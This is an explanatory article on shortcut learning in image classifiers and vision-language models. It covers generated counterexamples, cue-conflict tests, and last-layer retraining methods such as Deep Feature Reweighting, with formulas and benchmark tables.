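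Suppose a classifier associates blond hair with women. When the generator edits a picture of a blond woman so that the classifier labels it "not blond", it may make the face look male and leave the hair unchanged. The result is a picture of a blond man, a member of the rarest group in CelebA. The teacher only has to notice that the hair is still blond, so nobody needs to suspect in advance that the classifier relies on gender.

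Bender and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. All but the follicle dataset had 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives mean accuracy with all four groups weighted equally.

| Task (shortcut) | Before correction | Deep Feature Reweighting | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 53.0% | 79.6% |
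| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images (hospital) | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage of follicles (size) | 65.9% | 73.3% | 83.9% |

The method also worked when the training set contained no contradicting examples, which leaves Deep Feature Reweighting with nothing to balance. Delzer and Bender later found the method the most consistently effective of those they compared, but both had worked on the original study.

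In most experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on additional data without the correlation. Someone who had such a network could use it instead of the biased one. The other methods had perfect group labels, which is also unrealistic, so the comparison mainly shows how much good feedback can achieve. In a smaller test with the squares, human teachers were also effective. When a teacher accepted or rejected images at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the extra images don't help unless their labels are right.

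The generator also has to be good. With an older generator called ACE, accuracy stayed at its starting values of 51.1% on the squares and 55.3% on the cancer images. Another generator, DiME, lowered accuracy on the cancer images to 48.4%. Bender and colleagues explain that weaker generators may favour changes that affect few pixels, fail to produce a convincing edit, or produce edits that are too similar.

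Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, remove evidence from images instead of adding it. For a picture of a goose, their method chooses a class that the network rates as similar, such as a coot. It then searches step by step for the regions whose removal most shifts the network's prediction from "goose" towards "coot". It fills these regions with a blurred or averaged version of the image and trains the network on the result, still labelled "goose". CLIP's accuracy rose by 5.70 points on ImageNet and by 18.04 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

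These edited images aren't necessarily contradicting examples, because the method doesn't distinguish between the goose's neck and the pond behind it and may hide either one. The network learns to recognize the goose without a shortcut if the pond is hidden, and to use the head and wings as well if the neck is hidden. Both can make recognition more robust, but only hiding the pond reduces bias.

### New shortcuts from generated images

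Generated images can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose someone adds generated images to the rare groups of Waterbirds until they match the common ones in size. Most images of waterbirds on land would then be generated, while most images of landbirds on land would be real. If the generator leaves traces in its images, a network can classify birds on land by those traces. *From Fake to Real* (2023) shows that earlier methods did not correct this combined shortcut of background and image source. It proposes training the network first on generated images balanced across all groups and then on real ones, so that it never trains on both at once.

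Despite this risk, generated images can be more useful than the real ones available. *SAGE* (2026) compares the two for last-layer retraining, using the same estimated groups and the same number of images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 85.9% with generated images and 80.8% with real ones, and on CelebA it was 79.5% and 69.0%. According to *SAGE*, the real images did worse because balancing them means discarding most of the large groups, so the result depends on which images remain. But the generated images may also have helped because the network had not been trained on them, as it had on the real ones.

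### When shape and texture conflict

The cat with an elephant's skin, from the 2018 test of texture bias, is a contradicting example for a network that relies on texture. Researchers call such pictures cue-conflict images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws in the original test:

- The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer could rest on something else.
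- The texture covered the whole image, including the background, while the shape appeared in only one place.
- People gave their answers by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object that a conflict between two cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either in ordinary images. To measure that, they weakened or removed one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. Cutting an image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape too. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

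| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The large difference between the two ResNet-50s supports the conclusion about training. The comparison between shape and texture is weaker, because the edits were not equally strong. In the researchers' measurements on other photographs, a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in this experiment left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces,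 which could confuse a network regardless of how much shape is lost. The researchers acknowledge that their edits only weaken a cue and can introduce artefacts.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies further problems with the original test. The test is usually scored by dividing the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A network's shape score can even rise because it has become worse at recognising texture.

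In many of the images, one of the cues is barely visible. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the texture, their agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The test also considers only 16 broad classes. When networks could choose from all the classes they had learned, they correctly named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. Much of the supposed preference for texture may therefore come from images that the networks could hardly recognise.

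Kim and colleagues built a replacement that shows each cue separately, using classes that people recognise clearly by shape or by texture. Standard networks named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, again with all classes available. The networks can therefore use both cues, but the two figures don't directly measure a preference because the shapes and textures come from different classes.

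Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did. Many types of land cover, such as fields, are defined largely by their texture. Testing a network on satellite images where shape and texture conflict would not reveal a bias, because the answer based on texture may be correct.

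### Altered images of familiar things

Vision language models, which answer questions about images in text, can fail on contradicting examples in much the same way. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects, for instance by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini to count features such as these. The familiar subject acts as a shortcut because it suggests the usual answer, which a model can give without counting.

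All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the usual answer for the familiar subject. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. Asking the models to check their answers barely helped. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%, so the background was part of the problem. The models' image encoders also seem to have captured the information needed to count, since a linear classifier fitted to their features got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. This resembles the biased image classifiers that encode the bird but classify by the background. But this test requires access to a model's internal features, so it can't have covered the closed models that produced the scores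 above.

GPT-5 and Grok-4 performed similarly poorly in Vo and colleagues' tests. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images but only 15.1% on edited ones, and nearly all its errors matched the answer that prior knowledge would suggest. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 19.5% on the edited counting images. But on industrial images, GPT-5 did better after editing, answering 85.1% of questions correctly compared with 72.6% on the originals. On medical images, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 31.5% after editing, but some of those errors probably reflect the difficulty of the images, since it also got many of the originals wrong.

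Larger models weren't consistently better either. When asked whether an object was present, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 74.4% on edited images, compared with 31.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But on counting, the larger version scored 13.0% and the smaller one 14.8%. All the models named here date from 2025, so their scores may understate what models released in 2026 can do.

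## Debiasing by retraining the last layer

Contradicting examples can also help repair a network. The standard method is Kirichenko and colleagues' Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which fits a new last layer to group-balanced data. A few hundred images can be enough, but someone has to label their groups. Most later methods are designed to get the same result with fewer group labels.

### The algorithm

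DFR has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the biased training set in the ordinary way, without giving extra weight to any group or class.
2. Freeze the feature extractor, discard the last layer, and compute the features of a held-out set of images whose groups are known.
3. Keep every held-out image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
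4. Rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit until there are ten sets of weights, and use their average as the new last layer.

With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the fit in step 4 minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w* · *z*ᵢ + *b*))) + α(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

where *z*ᵢ stands for the rescaled features of image *i* and the sum runs over the balanced subset. The first part is the cross-entropy loss and the second is the L1 penalty. The strength of the penalty, α, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the weights on half of the held-out images, choose the α that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on all of them.

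An L1 penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so a feature that does little to reduce the loss gets a weight of exactly zero. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset of its four groups contains 532 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With more weights than images, logistic regression without the penalty can fit every image using features that have nothing to do with birds. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

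Averaging fits from several balanced subsets uses images that a single subset leaves out. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images but only 182 blond men, so a balanced subset contains 728 images. A single fit reached about 85% accuracy on the worst group. Averaging three fits raised this to 88.6%, and further fits added little.

### An example with two cues

Suppose a classifier has two cues, each of which is +1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird". The core cue *c*, the bird's shape, is right 90% of the time. The shortcut *s*, the background, is right 95% of the time. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and for each kind the cues make their errors independently. In 1,000 training images, the expected counts are:

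| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Core cue right | 855 | 45 |
| Core cue wrong | 95 | 5 |

The cues disagree in 140 images, and the shortcut is right in 95 of them. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a waterbird is

*c* log(0.90/0.10) + *s* log(0.95/0.05) = 2.20*c* + 2.94*s*

Logistic regression learns these weights if it has enough data. Because the shortcut's weight (2.94) is larger than the core cue's (2.20), the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two cues disagree. It gets all 950 aligned images right and all 50 contradicting images wrong, including the 45 in which the core cue is right.

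In group-balanced data, the shortcut predicts the label correctly only half the time, so its weight is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The core cue is as reliable as before, so it keeps its weight of 2.20. The classifier now relies on the bird's shape and classifies 90% of each group correctly, but its mean accuracy on data like the training set falls from 95% to 90%.

The balance doesn't have to be exact. If λ is the share of aligned examples, the shortcut's weight is log(λ/(1 − λ)), which is less than the core cue's weight when λ is below 0.9. Raising the share of contradicting examples from 5% to just over 10% would therefore be enough for the core cue to outweigh the shortcut whenever the two conflict. In photographs, some birds and backgrounds are clearer than others, so the improvement should be gradual rather than sudden.

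### Results on the benchmarks

The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022. All the methods start from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Standard training on a group-balanced subset | Training and choosing settings | 89.1% | 85.6% |
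| Group DRO | Training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Fitting the last layer and choosing α | 92.9% | 88.3% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO without needing group labels for the training set. On text, it also roughly matched group DRO at recognising toxic comments (70.1% against 69.9%), but it scored three points lower on a task about pairs of sentences.

Worst-group accuracy after retraining also depends little on how badly the original network performs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight networks on Waterbirds with different settings. Their worst-group accuracies ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network that started at 24.1% ended at 88.0%. Most of the variation that makes worst-group accuracy hard to compare between studies therefore seems to come from the last layer.

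The effect was smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one last layer on images with randomly swapped backgrounds and another on the original photographs, both to predict nine broad classes. Training on swapped backgrounds increased the share of predictions that stayed the same when the background changed, from 87.5% to 92.4%. On images that combined an object with another class's background, the classifier trained on swapped backgrounds predicted the background's class 11.2% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the other classifier.

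Another experiment retrained the last layer of an ImageNet model on images whose original texture had been replaced by the style of a painting. On cue-conflict images, this raised shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0% of all shape and texture answers. Training an entire network on the repainted images gave 81.4%, so retraining the last layer alone achieved only part of the possible increase.

### What group DRO changes

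Group DRO trains every layer, so its success could come from better features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained with and without group DRO. If group DRO had produced better core features, its networks should still have performed better after DFR retrained the last layer of both.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group before DFR | Worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
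| Standard | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The gap of almost 22 points disappeared. On the other datasets, no specialised training method was more than one or two points better than standard training after DFR. DFR also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal. The one exception was the satellite images, where the held-out and test images come from later years than the training images, so a new last layer can also adapt to changes over time.

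Waterbirds alone would be weak evidence, because ImageNet features do almost as well without any training on Waterbirds. The agreement across datasets makes the result more convincing, although group DRO could not be tested on the chest X-rays because their training images have no group labels.

The same comparison helps explain two common remedies, early stopping and penalties on large weights. Group DRO usually needs early stopping because its worst-group accuracy falls late in training. Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the network must have kept the core features. A penalty on large weights seems to work mainly through the last layer as well. On CelebA, of all the settings they tried, training without a penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest after it.

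### Why the data should be held out

The training set already contains some contradicting examples, so one could fit the new last layer to a balanced subset of it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. In the table, "rarest groups" refers to the two contradicting groups in Waterbirds and the blond men in CelebA.

| Data for the feature extractor | Source of balanced data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
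|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | Training set | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Training set without the rarest groups | Training set | 89.9% | 89.0% |
| Full training set | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, the extractor trained without images of blond men gave the better result by eight points. A network can memorise its rare training images, and their features then differ from those of new images of the same kind. A last layer fitted to the memorised images learns to rely on differences that are absent at test time. When Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features of Waterbirds images, the rare groups' training images were visibly displaced from the test images only when the extractor had been trained on them.

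The amount of data can't explain the CelebA result, since the validation set has 182 blond men and the training set has 1,387. It may contribute to the Waterbirds result, because the validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and the training set has only 56.

That difference also gives DFR an advantage over group DRO, which uses the validation set only to choose settings. The middle row of the table is a fairer comparison because DFR there uses the same data as group DRO for training and for choosing settings. In that row, DFR is 1.5 points behind group DRO on Waterbirds and level with it on CelebA. Delzer and Bender object more generally that evaluations with plenty of rare-group images in the validation set overestimate how well such methods would work in practice. Half of the Waterbirds validation images contradict the shortcut, compared with 5% of the training images.

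It's less clear whether the surplus images from the large groups have to be discarded. The alternative is to keep them all and draw from each group equally often, which repeats images from the small groups many times. Kirichenko and colleagues got only 67.7% on CelebA this way. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, reached 87.0% with the same sampling, but they used a penalty on squared weights and a different training procedure. The sampling alone therefore can't account for the poor result. Hill and colleagues later found that discarding images worked better on CelebA, in experiments without a penalty.

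### Balancing classes instead of groups

DFR requires someone to know the shortcut and label it in every held-out image. Class labels are usually available, so LaBonte and colleagues tried balancing only the classes. They used half of the validation set for retraining and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Balance of the held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 41.9% |
| Equal classes | 92.6% | 73.7% |
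| Equal groups | 92.4% | 87.0% |

The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks because each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water in the validation set, so balancing the classes also balances the groups.

On CelebA, balancing the classes weakens the shortcut without removing it. The validation set contains about 45 non-blond men for every blond man. Giving the two hair colours equal weight reduces the weighted ratio to about 8 to 1. Being male is then much weaker evidence against blond hair, but it can still mislead the classifier about some blond men.

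LaBonte and colleagues also varied the number of worst-group examples while keeping the total constant. The first quarter of these examples produced 67% of the improvement, averaged over two image and two text datasets. In CelebA, using a quarter leaves 23 blond men and 161 blond women, so one in eight blond people is a man. In the two-cue example, slightly more than one contradicting case in ten is also enough, though the exact threshold depends on the reliability chosen for the core cue.

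### Automatic Feature Reweighting

Just Train Twice uses a network's own errors in place of group labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) combines this idea with last-layer retraining. The method trains a network normally on 80% of the training set and retrains its last layer on the remaining 20%. Even if the network fits the first 80% perfectly, its errors on the held-out images can still stand in for group labels. The method therefore doesn't depend on stopping the first network's training at the right moment, as Just Train Twice does.

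Each held-out image *i* gets the weight

μᵢ = β exp(−γ*p*ᵢ) / (sum of the same expression over all held-out images)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label, and β is 1 divided by the number of held-out images in that image's class. The setting γ controls how much the errors count. If γ is 4.4, an image whose correct label gets a probability of 5% counts about 63 times as much as one of the same class whose correct label gets 99%. The new last layer then minimises

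Σᵢ μᵢ × cross-entropy of image *i* + λ × (squared distance from the original last-layer weights)

where λ is now the strength of a penalty that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. This prevents the last layer from fitting the few heavily weighted images at the expense of all the others.

On Waterbirds, a γ of 4.4 gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is much closer to equal than their shares of the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, clearly better than Just Train Twice, and 82.0% on CelebA, where the improvement over Just Train Twice was slight. In a pneumonia task where the source of the X-ray was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, not far below DFR's 59.8%.

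Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues still use validation images with group labels to choose γ and λ, but very few can be enough. With only five such images from Waterbirds, their method achieved nearly its full improvement, whereas DFR overfitted the five images and did worse than standard training. The choice of γ isn't critical on Waterbirds, since every value they tried between 0 and 30 gave an improvement. With plenty of group labels, DFR can be the better method, as it was on CelebA.

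The result on CelebA is weak because blond men, who have the lowest accuracy, aren't the only group with low accuracy. A second group, apparently the blond women, is 14 times as large, and any γ that gives the blond men enough weight gives this larger group too much. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues then trained a small network to find the best weighting based on the class label and the original network's predictions. It couldn't balance the groups either, because on CelebA the original network's errors contain too little information about them. When they used the true group labels to set the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 86%.

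### Looking for disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues select held-out images by disagreement instead of error, picking those on which the fully trained network differs most from a version saved earlier in training. They then get class labels for these images and fine-tune the last layer on them, starting from its existing weights. This can take as few as 20 new labels. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, again with group labels used to choose the settings.

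The selected images included more of the worst group than the held-out set as a whole. But fine-tuning on randomly selected images reached 91.1% and 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs for the CelebA figure. Most of the gain over the 73.7% from class-balanced retraining therefore didn't depend on how the images were selected. Fine-tuning on a small set, instead of fitting a new layer to a large one, may have helped by itself.

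### The apparent free lunch

LaBonte and colleagues split the available data at random, trained a network on 95% of it, and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with balanced classes both times. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than after class-balanced training on all the data, even though the two parts had the same group imbalance and neither step used group labels. They called this a "free lunch" and left open why it happens.

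Hill and colleagues first suspected that neural collapse biases the last layer. In neural collapse, the features of all training images in a class move towards the class average late in training. The average for landbirds would mostly reflect landbirds on land, so the last layer would learn a biased boundary. Features of held-out images don't collapse, because the network hasn't trained on them. Retraining the last layer on these images might therefore bring it closer to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under some conditions, that classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy.

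To measure collapse, they used

NC₁ = trace(*A* *R*⁺) / number of classes

where *A* describes how features vary around their own class average, *R* describes how the class averages differ from each other, and *R*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *R*. Complete collapse would mean a value of zero. An exact calculation for a ResNet-50 would need about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the trace with random vectors, which took about 2 megabytes.

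NC₁ fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant, even when training lasted more than three times as long as usual. Its values for training and held-out images were within a factor of ten of each other. However, the calculation used 100,352 numbers per image (7 × 7 × 2,048), so Hill and colleagues seem to have measured the features before pooling, when each is still recorded at 49 positions in the image. Differences in where the bird appears count as variation at that stage, but pooling removes them before the last layer. The pooled features could therefore have collapsed further than these measurements suggest.

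The second half of the hypothesis failed more clearly. If large margins made the classifier fair to every group, groups with larger margins in the held-out data should have had higher test accuracy, but the correlation between margin and accuracy was below 0.3 on Waterbirds and around 0.5 on CelebA. The last layer also approached the maximum-margin solution slowly and was still some distance from it after ten times the usual number of steps.

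### Group balance as the explanation

Hill and colleagues then tested whether the retrained network simply reflected the mix of groups in the held-out data. They varied the ratio of rare-group to common-group images between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They kept the total number of images fixed and the classes balanced. For comparison, they trained other networks in the standard way on both sets combined, so that neither procedure had more data.

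Retraining improved on standard training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it made results worse when the held-out set was less balanced. This is expected from the two-cue example, because refitting the weights to new data with the same proportions gives the same log-odds. Results were similar with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on both image datasets.

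Hill and colleagues also report that the worst-group accuracies of retrained and conventionally trained networks were strongly correlated on Waterbirds, with coefficients between 0.90 and 0.96. On CelebA the coefficients ranged from 0.35 to 0.93. These correlations are less direct evidence than the comparison itself. Each coefficient covers one held-out ratio, so it seems to describe what happens when only the balance of the training set changes. A high coefficient then means that a better-balanced training set also helps the retrained network, perhaps by improving its features.

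With the datasets' usual proportions and no class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or made no clear difference. Hill and colleagues therefore attribute the "free lunch" mainly to two features of the earlier experiments:

- LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in the first stage by drawing from the rare class more often. On CelebA, this makes worst-group accuracy deteriorate when the whole network trains for a long time, so retraining had a weak baseline to beat.
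- For Waterbirds, they had retrained on validation images, which are much better balanced than the training set.

The Waterbirds explanation may be incomplete, because LaBonte and colleagues also report that splitting the data helped, and they do not list the version that used only the training set as an exception. A 5% share of that set would contain about three waterbirds on land.

Retraining still has one advantage, which is that it can make up for a poor method of class balancing in the first stage. In those cases, class-balanced retraining brought worst-group accuracy back to about the level of the best method. The extractor's features were still good, and fitting a linear layer to fixed features avoids the instability of training the whole network. A few combinations beat every conventionally trained network by more than one standard deviation, but some of these results could be due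 to chance, since there were dozens of combinations with three runs each.

The same explanation applies to Automatic Feature Reweighting, which gives the rare groups a larger share of the loss. If γ is 0, the errors no longer affect the weights and the method becomes class-balanced retraining. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR probably sets an upper limit for methods that don't use group labels. But equal groups aren't always best, since worst-group accuracy fell in their experiments on pairs of sentences as the groups approached equal size. On the same task, one of LaBonte and colleagues' methods that retrain without group labels reached 73.3%, compared with 70.8% for their version of DFR.

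### Retraining without any balancing

Whitening the features before retraining, which gives every direction the same variance, is a possible alternative to balancing the data. It requires no group labels, and Holstege and colleagues found that it can also improve DFR. With 532 images and 2,048 features, however, the variances are hard to estimate, and plain whitening can greatly inflate directions that contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

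Whitening still needs examples that contradict the shortcut. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that a maximum-margin classifier gives to a core feature and a shortcut in simulated data with many noise features. With their formula and settings, the core feature contributes about 46 times as much to the score as the shortcut if 10% of examples contradict the shortcut, and about 5 times as much if 1% do. As the share approaches zero, the two contributions become equal, because nothing in the data then distinguishes the core feature from the shortcut.

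Every form of last-layer retraining depends on information about which examples the shortcut gets wrong. DFR gets this information from group labels, while the other methods get it indirectly from errors, disagreements or class frequencies. None of them can get it from held-out data in which the shortcut always predicts the correct label.

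## When core features are missing or entangled with the shortcut

Last-layer retraining can fail even when the held-out data are perfectly balanced. The feature extractor may not have learned the core feature well enough for any last layer to use it, or it may encode the core feature and the shortcut in the same numbers, so that a last layer can't use one without the other. Both failures lead to low accuracy after retraining, but they require different fixes.

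### Distinctions the training labels did not require

*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tested what a network learns when a shortcut is never wrong. It combined handwritten digits with photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs, and labeled each image by its photograph alone. In the training images, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore ruled out two of the four labels, and the network could choose between the other two by telling vehicles from animals, without having to tell a car from a truck or a cat from a dog.

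The test images combined digits and photographs freely. When the digit was the one that had appeared with cars and cats, the network predicted one of those two labels 99.73% of the time and labelled 99% of the dogs as cats. Du then applied DFR and compared the results with those of a network trained on the photographs alone.

| Network | Correct label | Correct broad category (vehicle or animal) |
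|---|---|---|
| Trained with digits | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| Trained with digits, after DFR | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Trained on photographs alone | 87.75% | 98.30% |

When the retrained network got the broad category right, it chose the correct label within it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89% for the network trained on photographs alone. Its extractor had learned to separate the broad categories, as the labels required, but had learned much less about the distinctions within them, which the digit made unnecessary. Similarly, Kirichenko and colleagues largely failed to decode cars versus trucks on Dominoes after training with a perfect correlation. A decoding test should therefore use the task's exact labels, since a test of vehicles versus animals would have missed the problem.

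Du suspects the missing information is lost in the intermediate layers, but these accuracy figures can't show where the loss occurs. Du also notes that such extreme effects may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

### Training for richer features

If the core feature is weak, one option is to strengthen it before debiasing. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain why the order matters. They analyse a small convolutional network trained first with standard training and then with invariant risk minimisation. This method uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and penalises the network if the best classifier differs between them.

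In their model, standard training strengthens both features, and the shortcut grows faster if it predicts the label better. If the core feature is already strong when the second method starts, that method strengthens it further and weakens the shortcut. If the core feature is still very weak, the method weakens it further. A network trained with a heavy penalty from the start learns neither feature.

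Their remedy, Feature Augmented Training, begins with a round of ordinary training. Before each later round, it sorts the training images into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then attaches a new last layer and minimises

largest loss among the sets to learn from + λ × (sum of the losses on the sets to retain)

The sets to learn from are the full training set and the misclassified images from each earlier round. The sets to retain are the images that earlier rounds classified correctly, and the last layers from those rounds must stay accurate on them. The final classifier averages all the last layers.

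Chen and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with noisy labels, where the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation reached 59.8% accuracy with frozen features from standard training and 70.6% with features from the new method. With DFR, however, the gains were small on more realistic data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.5% on satellite images and stayed at 77.3% on toxic comments, while mean accuracy on tissue images rose from 95.1% to 95.3%. These changes are within the variation between runs, so either standard training had missed little that a last layer could use, or the extra rounds didn't find what it had missed.

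Extra rounds can also destroy features. On the coloured digits, accuracy on shifted test data was 11% after one round, 71% after two and 10% after three. In the third round, accuracy on the images the method was meant to retain fell from 88% to 44%. Since these are training images, the user can watch for a fall like this to decide when to stop, without any unbiased data.

The method sorts the images without group labels, but it relies on the network making errors. In Du's training images, the digit and the broad category together always give the correct label. A network that has learned both makes no errors, so the next round has nothing new to learn from. Solving this requires different training images, or an extractor pretrained on data that requires telling cars and trucks apart.

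### When mixed features can be separated

Entanglement is harder to recognise, because a last layer can sometimes separate features that are mixed. Let *c* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *s* be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The table shows three extractors that each produce two numbers, and every number depends on both the bird and the background.

| First number | Second number | Weights that leave only the bird |
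|---|---|---|
| *c* + *s* | *c* − *s* | ½ and ½ |
| *c* + *s* | 2*c* + 2*s* | none |
| *c* + *s* | *c* + 0.9*s* | −9 and 10 |

With the first extractor, adding the two numbers cancels the background. With the second, any weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ give a score of (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂)(*c* + *s*), so the bird and the background count equally no matter how much balanced data is used for retraining.

The third extractor can be corrected in principle, but the large weights also amplify noise. If each number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 1.35, which is larger than the signal from the bird. Smaller weights would reduce the noise but leave some of the background in the score. DFR's penalty on large weights also favors smaller ones, and the right weights are hard to estimate from only a few hundred held-out images. Real networks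 can fall anywhere between these cases, so last-layer retraining won't necessarily fail just because a feature responds to both properties.

### How pooling mixes the signals

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measure how strongly a network or a single feature depends on each part of an image. They replace the core part with the core part of another image and record how much the output changes. They then do the same for the shortcut part. The Core Effect Percentage is

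average over images of [core effect / (core effect + shortcut effect)] × 100%

where each effect is the sum of the absolute changes in the output. A value near 100% means that the output depends almost entirely on the core part, and a value near 0% that it depends almost entirely on the shortcut. A feature that responds equally to both scores about 50%.

They applied this to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on a ten-class version of Dominoes in which the core feature is a photograph. The network's last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps, each recording how strongly one feature is present at each position in the image. After training on biased data, many maps had overall values around 50%. But individual positions within a map often had values close to 0% or 100%, so the two signals were still in different places.

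The next step, average pooling, replaces each map with its mean. If a map contains *c* in one half and *s* in the other, the pooled feature is (*c* + *s*)/2, and the last layer can no longer tell which half contributed what. Chew and Wang replace the plain average with a weighted one:

feature *j* = Σ *a*ⱼ(*p*) × *A*ⱼ(*p*), summed over all positions *p*

Here *A*ⱼ(*p*) is the value of map *j* at position *p*, and *a*ⱼ(*p*) is the weight of that position. Average pooling gives every position the same weight. Their attention module instead calculates the weights for each image by comparing the content at each position with a set of learned query vectors. They train this module and the last layer on 1,000 balanced images while keeping the convolutional layers fixed.

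| Method | Core Effect Percentage of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention in place of average pooling | 95.2% |
| Standard training on data without the shortcut correlation | 95.6% |

Attention thus reduced reliance on the digit to almost the level of a network trained on data where the digit didn't help predict the label. Extra capacity alone doesn't explain this, because retraining the last convolutional layer adjusts many more weights than the attention module has. When Chew and Wang trained the module to recognise the digit instead, the score fell to 6.1%, so the module can select either signal.

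For predictions, however, the measure shows reliance, not entanglement. A last layer that gives equal weight to one clean core feature and one clean shortcut feature would also score about 50%. The 81.6% after DFR is better evidence of entanglement, because fitting the last layer to balanced data should remove its reliance on the digit if the features allow it. Part of the remaining reliance could come from fitting weights for 512 features to only 1,000 images.

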